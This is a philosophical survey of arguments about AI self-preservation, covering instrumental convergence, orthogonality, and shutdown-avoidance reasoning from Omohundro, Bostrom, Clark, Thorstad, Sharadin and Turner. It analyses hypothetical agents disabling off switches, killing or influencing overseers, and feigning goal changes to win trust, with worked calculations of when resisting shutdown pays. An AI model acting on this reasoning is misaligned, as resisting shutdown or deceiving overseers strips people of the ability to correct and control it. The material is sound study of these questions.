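Another objection, which *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* calls the "motivating belief objection", is that some true beliefs motivate anyone who holds them to act in a certain way. If more intelligent agents have more true beliefs, a superintelligent agent must have certain goals and cannot have others. If the motivating beliefs are moral, the agent would act morally, so it would not end itself for no reason if doing so were wrong.

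Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three claims that must be true for this argument to work: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and any such agent that learns it will act on it. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström, a mathematician, calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but thinks it deserves a probability above zero.

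Müller and Cannon make this objection by distinguishing two kinds of intelligence. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals. They doubt it for general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human cognitive abilities, because people can ask whether a goal is worth having and change it. An agent that greatly exceeded people in almost every domain should be able to do the same.

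Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Those who warn of catastrophe from AI suppose that the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. Their objection applies equally to a superintelligent agent whose goal is its own non-existence. If the agent can work out that a backup copy stands in its way, it should also be able to ask whether non-existence is a good goal.

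Häggström agrees that a superintelligent agent could ask such a question, but says it needs a standard for answering it. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to care about ecosystems instead still has its old goal while it wonders. It will therefore ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer will usually be the old one. It might learn that killing all humans breaks the Ten Commandments, or reduces the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, and accept this as true without caring. By the same reasoning, an agent that wants to stop existing would ask which goal made that more likely, and would normally keep the goal it has.

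Häggström allows exceptions that come from bargaining. In his example, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip the captor comes across if the maximiser refuses, but will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser changes its goal because that leads to more paperclips. A captor could similarly tell an agent that wants to end that it will be deleted in a year if it gives up that wish, and kept running for ever if it doesn't. The agent would then give up the wish, because doing so would bring about its end.

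Häggström acknowledges a weakness in his reply. The reply assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, and the Moral Realism Tall Order, if true, would undermine that assumption.

Bostrom has other replies, which don't depend on how an agent with a fixed goal would judge a new one. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. If Hume was right, no moral discovery could by itself overcome an agent's wish to stop existing. But Bostrom's case doesn't require Hume to be right. Even if some beliefs can motivate action, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Someone might also build a system that plans very well but is so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

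*Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* notes that firm moral realists would reject the suggestion about overriding desires, because they would hold that moral beliefs are probably the ones that override everything else. It is harder to rule out a very intelligent agent that lacks those beliefs, since being good at getting what one wants requires many true beliefs, but perhaps not true beliefs about morality.

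Parfit imagines a man who is indifferent to pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. This man is closer to an agent that is indifferent to survival than any paperclip maximiser is. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. Parfit gives no reason for the man's earlier indifference, stipulating that "This indifference is a bare fact."

Suppose an agent cares about everything that happens to it up to midnight on 31 December, but doesn't care at all whether it exists afterwards. This preference is as arbitrary as the man's, but it need not make the agent any worse at predicting or planning.

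Even if the moral objection succeeds, a morally enlightened agent need not want to survive. Müller and Cannon think there are arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might come to accept this view. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's book in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering matter. A superintelligent agent would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. This would kill everyone, because human brains are far from that arrangement.

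The agent's own hardware would probably fall short of the ideal too. The agent would have a moral reason to survive and convert other matter while any remained, and then to convert itself. Moral insight might therefore replace an arbitrary wish to end with a duty to continue, a duty to end, or one followed by the other. The objection implies that sufficiently intelligent agents in the same circumstances would tend to agree about whether to end, but not what they would conclude.

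### Goals that refer to the agent itself

An agent's wish to stop existing might also seem suspect because it refers to the agent itself. Häggström (2018) examines self-referential contradictions in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, as one of four challenges to the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. The other three concern physics, moral realism and the messiness of human motivation. He judges the criticisms "far from conclusive", though he thinks they call for some caution about predictions based on the theses.

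The standard example of a troublesome self-referential goal is Bostrom's case of an agent's urgent desire to be stupid. Müller and Cannon assume that he put "more or less" into the thesis to allow for such paradoxes. But an agent can be intelligent while wanting to be stupid, and can exist while wanting to end, because having a goal is different from having achieved it. The contradiction would be in being superintelligent and stupid at once, or in both existing and not existing.

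An agent's goal of ending its own existence is contradictory only if achieving it also requires the agent to still exist. For example, an agent could never succeed at ending and then checking for itself that it had ended. The goal of ending alone does not require the agent to survive, so self-reference by itself does not make a goal incoherent. The podcast interview *Haggstrom on AI motivations and risk* (2019) lists self-referential goals and incoherent goals as separate topics.

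Even a real contradiction would only add an exception to the orthogonality thesis. As one participant in the online discussion *Self reference breaks the orthogonality thesis* points out, the thesis claims only that intelligence and goals are independent "in principle".

### Goals that remove their own holders

An agent's goal of ending itself may be coherent and still not last. Unlike a mind that makes itself stupid, which might become intelligent again, a mind that ends itself no longer exists. How long such an agent lasts depends on how urgent its goal is, how many opportunities it gets, and how well it uses them.

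Intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals, including the goal of ending its own existence. A poor planner might try for years to delete itself and fail, while a better one might succeed in an afternoon. The most capable agents with this goal would then disappear first. Even if the goal were equally common at every level of intelligence to begin with, it would become rarer among the more intelligent agents that remained. An observer who saw only the remaining agents might wrongly conclude that intelligence makes agents abandon such goals.

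A simple example gives an idea of the speed. Of 1,000 agents, 500 want to end, and each of these has a 10% chance of succeeding on any day. The other 500 carry on indefinitely, and nobody creates any new agents. The expected number of self-ending agents left after *t* days is

*500 × 0.9^t*

| Day | Self-ending agents left | Other agents | Self-ending share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
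| 7 | 239 | 500 | 32% |
| 14 | 114 | 500 | 19% |
| 30 | 21 | 500 | 4% |
| 60 | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |

Someone who surveyed the agents on day 30 would find self-ending goals in only 4% of them, and might infer that such goals had always been rare. That share depends heavily on the daily chance of success. At 1% a day, about 370 of the 500 agents with self-ending goals would remain after 30 days, and they would make up 43% of the population. If operators prevented the agents from ending themselves, the share would stay at half.

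Agents that are indifferent overall to survival would not disappear in this way, because they do nothing to bring about their end. They would be at a disadvantage only if something else destroyed agents that took no precautions. Their numbers might then fall too, at a rate that depended on the danger rather than their goals.

Competition could have a similar effect by changing agents' goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine thousands of superintelligent agents that compete for limited resources and barely survive. Each can gain an advantage by replacing part of its original goal with a goal that leads other agents to treat it better. The survivors end up with almost the same utility function, which is very nearly optimal for survival.

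Competition would remove an agent that wants to end, but it would not first change the agent's goal. A paperclip maximiser accepts a diluted goal because it can make more paperclips if it survives with that goal than if it is destroyed with the old one. An agent that wants to end has no such reason to compromise, since a rival that destroyed it would give it what it wanted.

Changing its goals can also give an agent a new reason to destroy itself. In a story Miller and colleagues use to introduce their argument, a paperclip maximiser adopts a concern for humanity so that people will not turn it off. Later it worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism that would restore the original goal. It briefly considers destroying itself to prevent this, but decides the risk is too small to justify it.

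Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. In the strong version, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in any given environment. In the weak version, for more or less any such pair there are some environments in which the two are compatible. They offer their examples as evidence against the strong version only. The persistence argument also counts only against the strong version. It gives a reason to doubt that intelligent agents would keep self-ending goals for long where they are free to act on them, but an agent with such a goal might last for years in an environment where it could not end itself.

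The table also leaves out the people who make AI systems. Heylighen emphasises that technologies spread because they are useful to people, and that machine learning has largely automated this selection by adjusting models in response to feedback. People copy a program or a set of weights, which can outlast any running agent. If operators start 50 new self-ending agents every day, they replace the 50 that end on an average day, and the population stays at 500. If they start only 5 a day, the population settles at about 50, or 9% of all the agents. The share of self-ending agents then depends on how much people want their work as well as on how quickly they end.

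People may want the work of an agent that favours its own non-existence as much as any other agent's. If someone needs one question answered, an agent that answers it and then ceases to exist is as useful as one that answers it and waits, but an agent that ceases to exist before answering is useless. Selection for usefulness would therefore remove agents that end themselves at the first opportunity, but could leave those that do so when the work is done.

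This protection would weaken if AI systems began to copy themselves. Heylighen warns that if agents could replicate and their copies varied, selection might favour whichever agents produced the most copies, as it does with parasites. Such agents might come to compete with humans for electrical power. Under such selection, a design that ended before copying itself would die out, but one that made several copies and then ended could still spread.

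## The view that most goals give a reason to survive, and its critics

Selection can produce agents that try to survive, but Omohundro and Bostrom expect such agents even without it. They argue that an agent with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if the agent still exists. A machine built only to play chess may therefore resist being switched off. Critics mostly accept that survival is often useful, but dispute how much follows from that.

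### The chess robot and the coffee robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that a chess-playing robot could do harm. Unless its designers take special precautions, he says, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He thinks these behaviours come from the nature of any system that pursues a goal, so nobody has to program them.

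*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a text on his website, explains the reasoning. The robot compares possible futures by how much chess it plays and wins in them. It plays none in a future where someone has unplugged it, so it adopts the subgoal of preventing this. Roboticists often reassure nervous onlookers by saying that they can always unplug the machine, but if the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to do so, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. Its utility function counts only chess, so nothing in it weighs against murder. The same reasoning gives the robot a reason to avoid damage.

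Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues even more briefly that if your goal is to play good chess, you should try to stay on, because you play no chess when you are turned off. He says his nine-year-old nephew can explain this to his friends, yet some people at his lectures have objected angrily. His "should" means only that staying on would serve the goal. It becomes a prediction about a machine only if the machine can work this out and acts on it.

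The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if it is dead, so it has a reason to keep itself running even though nobody gave it a wish to live. Russell's example is in one way more striking than Omohundro's, in which there is always another game of chess to play. Fetching one cup of coffee is a small goal that the robot can finish, yet survival is still useful until it does.

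Bostrom lists two ways of predicting a superintelligent agent's behaviour that do not rely on convergent instrumental reasons. If competent designers gave the agent a particular goal, one can expect it to pursue that goal. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. Knowing either of these things could override the general expectation that an agent will preserve itself. For example, someone who knew that designers had successfully given an agent the goal of shutting down would expect it to try to shut down, even if most other goals would give it a reason to survive.

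Bostrom also thinks that predictions based on instrumental reasons become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goal. By the same reasoning, a more intelligent agent should also be better at noticing when its goal no longer gives it any reason to survive.

### Drives, goals and bodies

Omohundro defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he compares them to human drives and considers some good and others quite disturbing. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. *Instrumental succession* reports that others have objected to Omohundro's "want" and "try" as well, because these words also imply desire.

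If an agent's only reason to survive is to deliver the coffee, that reason ends once the coffee is delivered, though an urge to survive might persist. But an agent can tend to preserve itself without having such an urge, so Omohundro's argument and Bostrom's can lead to the same prediction.

Bostrom considers survival less fundamental for software than goal-content integrity, his term for keeping one's final goals unchanged. An agent is more likely to act on its present goals in the future if it still has them then. In his view, humans may seem to care more about staying alive because survival is usually one of their final goals. A program with an exact copy elsewhere, like the pi calculator with a twin, could accept its own shutdown but resist an operator who wanted to leave it running with a different goal.

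He imagines agents that swap memories, download skills and redesign their own personalities. A population of them might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons, and an observer might find it easier to keep track of goals than of individuals.

Bostrom allows several exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or because others have preferences about what its goals should be. It might have a final goal about its own motives, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part would take more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. An Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) essay on Bostrom's book questions the first exception, because an agent that wanted to win trust could keep its old goals in reserve and only pretend to have changed.

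The same essay ranks goal-content integrity above survival because the need to survive depends heavily on the final goal, while the need to keep that goal does not. For example, an agent that wants to stop existing has no lasting reason to survive, but while it exists, it has a reason to stop anyone from replacing its goal with a wish to live.

### When survival serves a goal

As the earlier examples suggested, survival helps an agent achieve a goal only if the goal concerns the future, the agent can still affect the outcome, and nothing else would achieve the goal equally well. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, borrows Aristotle's term "hypothetical necessity" for such requirements. A system needs things such as its own continued operation only if it has an end to pursue over an extended period in a particular environment.

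Russell's robot can be used to work out how much survival is worth. Suppose that its only goal is for the coffee to arrive, and that it values nothing else. Then

*gain from surviving = P(coffee arrives | robot on) − P(coffee arrives | robot off)*

where *P* stands for probability. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Robot on | Robot off | Gain from surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
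| Only this robot can fetch the coffee | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| A less reliable robot would go instead | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| An equally good robot stands by | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| The coffee has already arrived | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| There is no coffee to be had | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This robot leaks oil into the cup, and a sound one stands by | 0.40 | 0.95 | −0.55 |

The robot has the same goal and the same intelligence in every row, but its reason to survive ranges from strong to negative. In the last row, it would do best to switch itself off. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a similar example, in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goals decides to destroy itself so that the other can control the universe.

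A positive gain does not settle whether the robot will resist a shutdown, because resisting can have costs of its own. Suppose that it is the only robot available and could disable its off switch, but that this would take time and lower its chance of delivering the coffee from 0.95 to 0.90. If there is a 10% chance that its owner would otherwise switch it off, leaving the switch alone gives a chance of success of

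*0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855*

so the robot does better to disable the switch. If the chance of a shutdown is only 2%, leaving the switch alone gives 0.931, and the robot does better not to bother. The two options are equally good when the chance of a shutdown is a little over 5%.

Even a mediocre backup raises that threshold. With the less reliable robot from the second row ready to take over, a 10% risk of shutdown leaves the chance of success at 0.925, which is better than 0.90. The first robot would then defend itself only if the risk of shutdown was above 20%. At lower risks, its survival still has some value, but not enough to justify the trouble of defending itself.

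Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, defends a version of the argument that depends on this kind of comparison. He treats human oversight as an ongoing possibility that someone will override the agent's goal. If the agent must operate for some time to achieve the goal, and sees no benefit in being overridden, that possibility lowers its expected success. The agent would therefore gain from making an override less likely. Clark calls this gain an incentive if the agent can reduce the risk without giving up more than it gains, and a "regret" if it can't. The agent might remove the people who could override it, but it might instead comply with them, influence them or make itself indispensable, depending on the drawbacks of each option.

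His argument applies to an agent that regards its goal as settled. But the coffee robot might be unsure what its owner wants. If the owner reaches for the switch because the milk has gone off, the robot can learn from the attempted shutdown that bringing the coffee would be a mistake. Clark accepts that an agent uncertain of its objective may prefer to defer to people, provided its uncertainty is well judged and the people act rationally. The robot in the table, by contrast, is certain of its goal and learns nothing from the owner's behaviour.

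### Agents with more than one goal

Survival can serve one of an agent's goals, as noted earlier, without serving its goals taken together. Thorstad makes this point in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, where he examines the claim that it would be hard to design a competent agent that people could shut down when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. He reconstructs the argument from instrumental convergence in three steps:

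- AIC-1: for a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would increase its chances of achieving the goal by preserving itself.
- AIC-2: therefore, for a wide range of final goals and situations, agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation.
- AIC-3: therefore, for a wide range of final goals and situations, agents with those goals are likely to avoid shutdown.

AIC-1 considers goals one at a time, so the point about whole sets of goals counts against inferring AIC-2 from it. A defender of AIC-2 would have to show that self-preservation serves a wide range of whole sets of goals and explain how an agent balances conflicting goals.

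Suppose the coffee robot also has the final goal of obeying its owner, who asks it to switch itself off before it has fetched the coffee. Let the arrival of the coffee count for 1 and obedience for *w*. Staying on is worth 0.95 and switching off is worth *w*, so the robot resists if *w* is 0.5 and complies if *w* is 2. AIC-1 is true in both cases, since staying on would make the coffee more likely to arrive. A robot that refused to trade any obedience for coffee would comply whatever the numbers were, so the choice depends on how a robot balances its goals as well as on the weights it gives them.

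The step from AIC-2 to AIC-3 also depends on what kind of shutdown the agent expects. Thorstad presents shutdown avoidance as a special case of self-preservation, but a shutdown can be temporary. If the coffee is due at eight and the owner always switches the robot on at seven, switching it off overnight doesn't affect its chances of having the coffee ready on time. The robot could strongly want to survive and still have no reason to resist being switched off.

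Even if all three steps hold, AIC-3 is weaker than the claim about catastrophe, because a catastrophe would make many goals harder to achieve. For example, a robot whose goal is to serve coffee to people for as long as possible would have nobody to serve after human extinction.

Defenders can reply to the point about sets of goals by noting that a set may have only one member. If a wide range of single goals favours survival, then so does a wide range of sets, since each of those goals could be an agent's only goal. The orthogonality thesis allows single-goal agents, and Omohundro's chess robot is one. This reply defends the claim about a "wide range" of possible agents but makes it less informative about the agents people will build. Those may have many goals, and if designers succeed in including respect for human decisions, that goal will often favour accepting a shutdown.

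Clark has a reply that also applies to agents with benevolent goals. An agent that values human welfare has a reason not to destroy humanity, but it can make people less likely to use an off switch without harming anyone. Even if it harmed the few people in charge of the switch, this would matter little if its goal is to increase everyone's total welfare, since 100 overseers, for example, are only one in 80 million of the world's 8 billion people. So valuing human welfare does not by itself make an agent accept a shutdown. Thorstad's objection is stronger for goals that directly concern people's choices, such as respecting a request to stop.

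### Surviving rather than doing something else

An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it "promotes" one of the agent's goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's case fails once "promotes" is defined precisely. He mainly addresses Bostrom's claim that superintelligent agents would have reasons to acquire extreme amounts of resources, but he says the argument can be adapted to other dangerous behaviour.

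On one view, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline. Sharadin finds problems with each of the usual baselines. One baseline is the chance of success if the agent did nothing. Suppose a job applicant will get the job only by leaving the committee alone. Doing nothing is then the only way to succeed, but it can't count as promoting the goal, because it doesn't make success any more likely than the baseline.

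Another baseline is what would happen if the agent did not perform the action. Suppose that a letter to either the head of department or the dean would secure the job. If the applicant would otherwise write to the dean, writing to the head of department does not change the probability of getting the job, even though it guarantees success.

A third baseline is how likely success was just before the action. Sharadin imagines an academic who has an 88% chance of deciding to publish regularly, a 10% chance of deciding to publish sporadically and a 2% chance of deciding never to publish. These plans give chances of tenure of 95%, 75% and 0.1%. Before the decision, the overall chance is

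*0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911*

Deciding to publish sporadically lowers this to 0.75, so it would count as working against tenure, even though it is far better than not publishing.

Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in contrast to another action. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure when the alternative is never publishing, but not when it is publishing regularly. He thinks that reasons are contrastive in the same way, and that this makes Bostrom's conclusion no cause for alarm. In his example, a man called Brett has a reason, almost whatever his goals, to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, unless he wants to die. This gives people grounds to fear Brett only if those are likely to be his only options.

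He applies this to resources. Almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts rather than none, but that is dangerous only if the agent has no option in between. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts would be dangerous more often, but many goals don't give agents such a reason. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class would be worse off with a fortune.

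Goals with no natural limit, such as calculating digits of pi, seem to fit Bostrom's view better. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. He also distinguishes having resources from trying to get them. An agent that could use a vast fortune might still do better by pursuing a modest one, because trying to get the vast one could fail disastrously.

The contrastive objection is weaker against survival than against wealth. Wealth comes in degrees, but when someone reaches for a robot's off switch, the relevant contrast is often between staying on and going off. If the robot's goal is to fetch coffee, and it has not yet done so and has no replacement, staying on rather than going off clearly promotes that goal.

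Sharadin's point matters more for what the robot does to stay on. The robot might have a reason to disable the switch rather than be switched off, but no reason to disable it rather than ask its owner to wait five minutes, if asking would work just as well. The danger posed by its reason to survive therefore depends on what else it could do. His distinction between having something and pursuing it also applies, since a robot that would benefit from staying on may lose more than it gains by fighting shutdown.

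Sharadin considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal better. Each grain a sand-counter counts brings the world closer to one in which it has counted them all. Acquiring resources does not do this unless the goal is partly about resources. By the same reasoning, a coffee-delivering robot would not promote its goal merely by staying switched on, because a world with a working robot and no coffee fits the goal no better than a world with neither.

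That result is hard to accept, since it would also mean that charging the robot's battery before the trip did not promote the delivery. Sharadin notes that, for this sort of reason, people who hold the fit account usually combine it with one based on probability, which brings back the question of contrasts. On either account, ceasing to exist promotes the goal of an agent that aims to stop existing, because it makes success more likely than continuing would and makes the world fit the goal.

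### Whether an agent must keep its goal

The coffee robot has a reason to survive only as long as its goal is to get the coffee delivered. If a rational agent can drop its goals, it could lose this reason too. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Their argument is about goal preservation, or "goal-content integrity", but it also bears on survival, especially for software whose survival may consist largely in keeping the same goals.

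The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes an instrumentally rational person as one who adopts suitable means to her ends. Southan and colleagues call this means-rationality and distinguish it from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means required for any goal the agent has. While the agent has the goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it, and by the time it fails, it no longer has the goal.

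Their argument resembles the wide-scope view of instrumental reason. Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, explains this view as a requirement either to intend the necessary means to an end or not to intend the end. A person can satisfy it by giving up the end.

An example from the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* concerns Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She fails on neither day, because nobody offered her cake on Monday and eating it was no longer her goal on Tuesday. Southan stresses that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and that he is not predicting that AI systems will abandon theirs. He claims only that they would not be instrumentally irrational if they did.

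Southan and his co-authors consider the objection that Ronya makes her mistake on Monday, when she knowingly sets herself up to fail. They call this the delay objection. They agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures that it will later lack a means it needs, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because an agent that has given up a goal no longer has that goal when it fails to achieve it.

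The best reply in the discussion uses the example of Marian, a painter who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She knows this and does not press the button. Her critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and declines to do something she knows is necessary to get one. Means-rationality requires taking the means to one's goals, so she can violate it before she has failed at anything.

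Some of the disagreement comes from different ways of scoring the future. Suppose an agent can make ten paperclips today and ten tomorrow. It could also change its goal tonight and make ten cakes tomorrow instead.

| Choice tonight | Paperclips | Cakes | Scored by today's goal | Scored by each day's own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Change to cakes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

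An agent that uses its current goal to judge the future will keep that goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* presents this as the usual argument about machines that maximise a utility function, which would never choose an action if they could predict that it would alter that function. An agent that instead judges each day by the goal it will have on that day has no reason to prefer either keeping or changing its goal. One participant in the discussion objects that this second kind of agent would be odd, because it would immediately want to switch to a very easy goal.

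Southan accepts neither description of the agent he has in mind. He defines a final goal broadly as anything an agent pursues for its own sake, and thinks an alien mind might have such a goal without caring about it in the way a person cares about not committing murder. His critics doubt that this would still be a goal. He grants that AI systems may preserve their goals for other reasons, such as being built to resemble humans, but points out that the convergence thesis was meant to cover very alien minds too.

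The reply about Marian is stronger for the agents that Omohundro and Bostrom describe, because they choose actions by their effect on what they want now. The timing argument is also hard to limit to cases where an agent changes its mind. A robot switched off for good no longer has any goals either, so it too never fails at a goal it has at the time. If this excused the robot, it would seem to excuse a parent who wants her children to have her house after her death but never makes a will, though she easily could. Most people would say that she had neglected her goal while she was alive. A goal can concern a time when its holder no longer has it, and an agent with such a goal can have reasons now to survive, keep the goal, or arrange for somebody else to act on it.

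### Goals that survival defeats

Both critics and supporters sometimes overstate the argument for survival. Gallow, a philosopher who criticises it, summarises it in a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* as the claim that an agent is more likely to achieve her ends, "whatever they may be", if she is alive. An agent whose end is to stop existing at once is a counterexample. The IEET essay makes an exception for immediate self-destruction and says that most other goals take time to achieve. The LessWrong Wiki lists further exceptions, such as a goal of using as few resources as possible.

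The word "immediate" matters because an agent that wants to stop existing may need to survive for a while first. If the only thing that can destroy it completely is a furnace across town, it has a reason not to break down on the way. It satisfies all three conditions for instrumental self-preservation until it arrives. Some self-ending goals therefore give an agent a reason to survive, though only for a limited time.

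The exceptions do not refute Bostrom's "wide range" thesis, and Sharadin accepts that one odd goal would not refute it. A critic would need to show that exceptions are so common, or so likely among the agents people build, that knowing an agent has a goal is little help in predicting whether it will try to survive.

Clark tries to make his argument without counting goals. He argues that if a goal requires an agent to operate for some time, shutting the agent down early must make success less likely. This is true of such goals, but it doesn't show whether an agent with an unknown goal has one of them. He acknowledges that Gallow, who considers agents with randomly chosen desires, gives no better than even odds that such an agent's choices will promote its survival.

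## How large a share of possible goals favours survival

Clark tries to avoid counting goals, but anyone who claims that most goals favour survival has to count them in some way. Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour one action and infinitely many favour the other. This applies to the choice between surviving and ceasing to exist. Calling one of these infinite collections larger requires a rule for weighing them, just as saying how much of a dartboard the bullseye covers requires a notion of area. Researchers have used several such rules, and the share of goals that favours survival varies greatly between them.

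### A toy case

Suppose an agent must choose one permanent end state. One option is shutdown, and in each of the *n* others the agent keeps running. The agent's goal gives every state a reward, but nobody knows what the goal is. One way to represent this ignorance is to draw each reward independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the numbers from 0 to 1. Two rewards then have no chance of being exactly equal, and each of the *n* + 1 states is as likely as any other to have the highest. So

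*P(shutdown is best) = 1/(n + 1)*

| Other end states (*n*) | Chance that shutdown is best | Chance that another state is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% |

If a robot can settle in any of 99 rooms or shut down, 99% of possible goals favour survival, but only because survival covers 99 of the 100 states. The calculation treats shutdown like any other state, so the robot has a 1% chance of preferring shutdown and the same chance of preferring the kitchen.

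The calculation also assigns zero probability to ties, so it leaves out agents that are indifferent between continuing and ending. Yet ordinary goals often produce ties. For example, an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips by noon is indifferent once it has met the deadline.

### Swapping rewards between states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extends this reasoning to agents that make many choices in a row. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, perhaps together with chance. Each state has a reward, and a reward *t* steps away counts for *γ^t* of its full value, where the discount rate *γ* is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy chooses actions that earn the highest expected total of these discounted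 rewards. The paper uses optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, so their method does not depend on one particular probability distribution over goals. Suppose the states are shutdown, the kitchen and the garden, and the rewards are 5, 2 and 0. Two of the six possible assignments give the 5 to shutdown. If the agent can stay in any of the three states for ever, a third of the assignments favour shutdown and two-thirds favour survival, as in the toy case with *n* = 2. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote, and count a claim as true for "most" reward functions if, in every such set of assignments, at least as many support it as oppose it.

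The proof takes a reward function that makes shutdown best and swaps shutdown's reward with that of another state where the agent could stay. The new reward function makes the other state better than shutdown, so each reward function that favours shutdown is matched by at least one that does not. Each reward function counts once, however likely anyone is to choose it, although some may be likelier than others in practice, according to a footnote in the paper.

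The main result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which is the limit as *γ* approaches 1. For any given state, most reward functions make it best for such an agent not to stay there for ever, provided that it could stay for ever in some other state. This applies to the kitchen as well as to shutdown. But a robot can pass through the kitchen on its way elsewhere, whereas Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a state with no way out. A robot that would do best to end up elsewhere must therefore avoid shutdown altogether.

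The future has to matter a great deal because better states may take time to reach. Suppose shutdown is available at once and earns 0.6 per step from then on. The best other state earns 0.8 per step but takes three steps longer to reach, and the agent earns nothing on the way. Going there is better only if

*0.8 × γ³ > 0.6*

which requires *γ* to be above about 0.91. An agent with a *γ* of 0.5 would shut down. At *γ* = 0 only the next state's reward counts, so the options that lie beyond it give the agent no reason to stay on.

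Turner and colleagues also define an agent's power in a state, roughly, as the best average reward it could obtain from there, averaged over the possible reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, power is 1/2 in shutdown, where the agent has to accept that state's reward, and 2/3 where it can choose between two permanent states. But most goals don't always favour the action that leads to more power. In one example, an action that leads to a power of 3/4 is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, even though the alternative leads to a power of 2/3, because the first action is a detour for most reward functions. So even if survival almost always left an agent with more power, most goals might not favour it.

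They illustrate the shutdown result with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts can kill the player. If going left means dying at once, most reward functions favour going right, because that leaves thousands of lasting outcomes reachable. But each "game over" state shows the final position of the game, so deaths in different positions count as different states, and some of the outcomes to the right may be deaths. The result therefore gives the player a reason not to die now, which is weaker than a reason never to die.

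In a variation on the toy case, a robot can arrange a room in nine ways, and after each it can stay on or shut down for good. That gives 18 end states, nine with the robot on and nine with it off. If their rewards are independent, half of all goals favour ending up switched off. But shutting down immediately reaches just one of the 18 states, the one with the robot off and the room as it is now, so only about 6% of goals favour it. Another 44% favour rearranging the room before shutting down. So 94% of goals favour surviving for the moment, though only 50% favour surviving in the end.

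These results apply only to optimal agents that can see the full state of their environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxes both assumptions. It finds similar tendencies in a range of decision procedures, including learned ones, if they are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing their objective can redirect their choices. The result covers many more agents, but it still counts goals by rearranging them.

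### Goals that fit an agent's training

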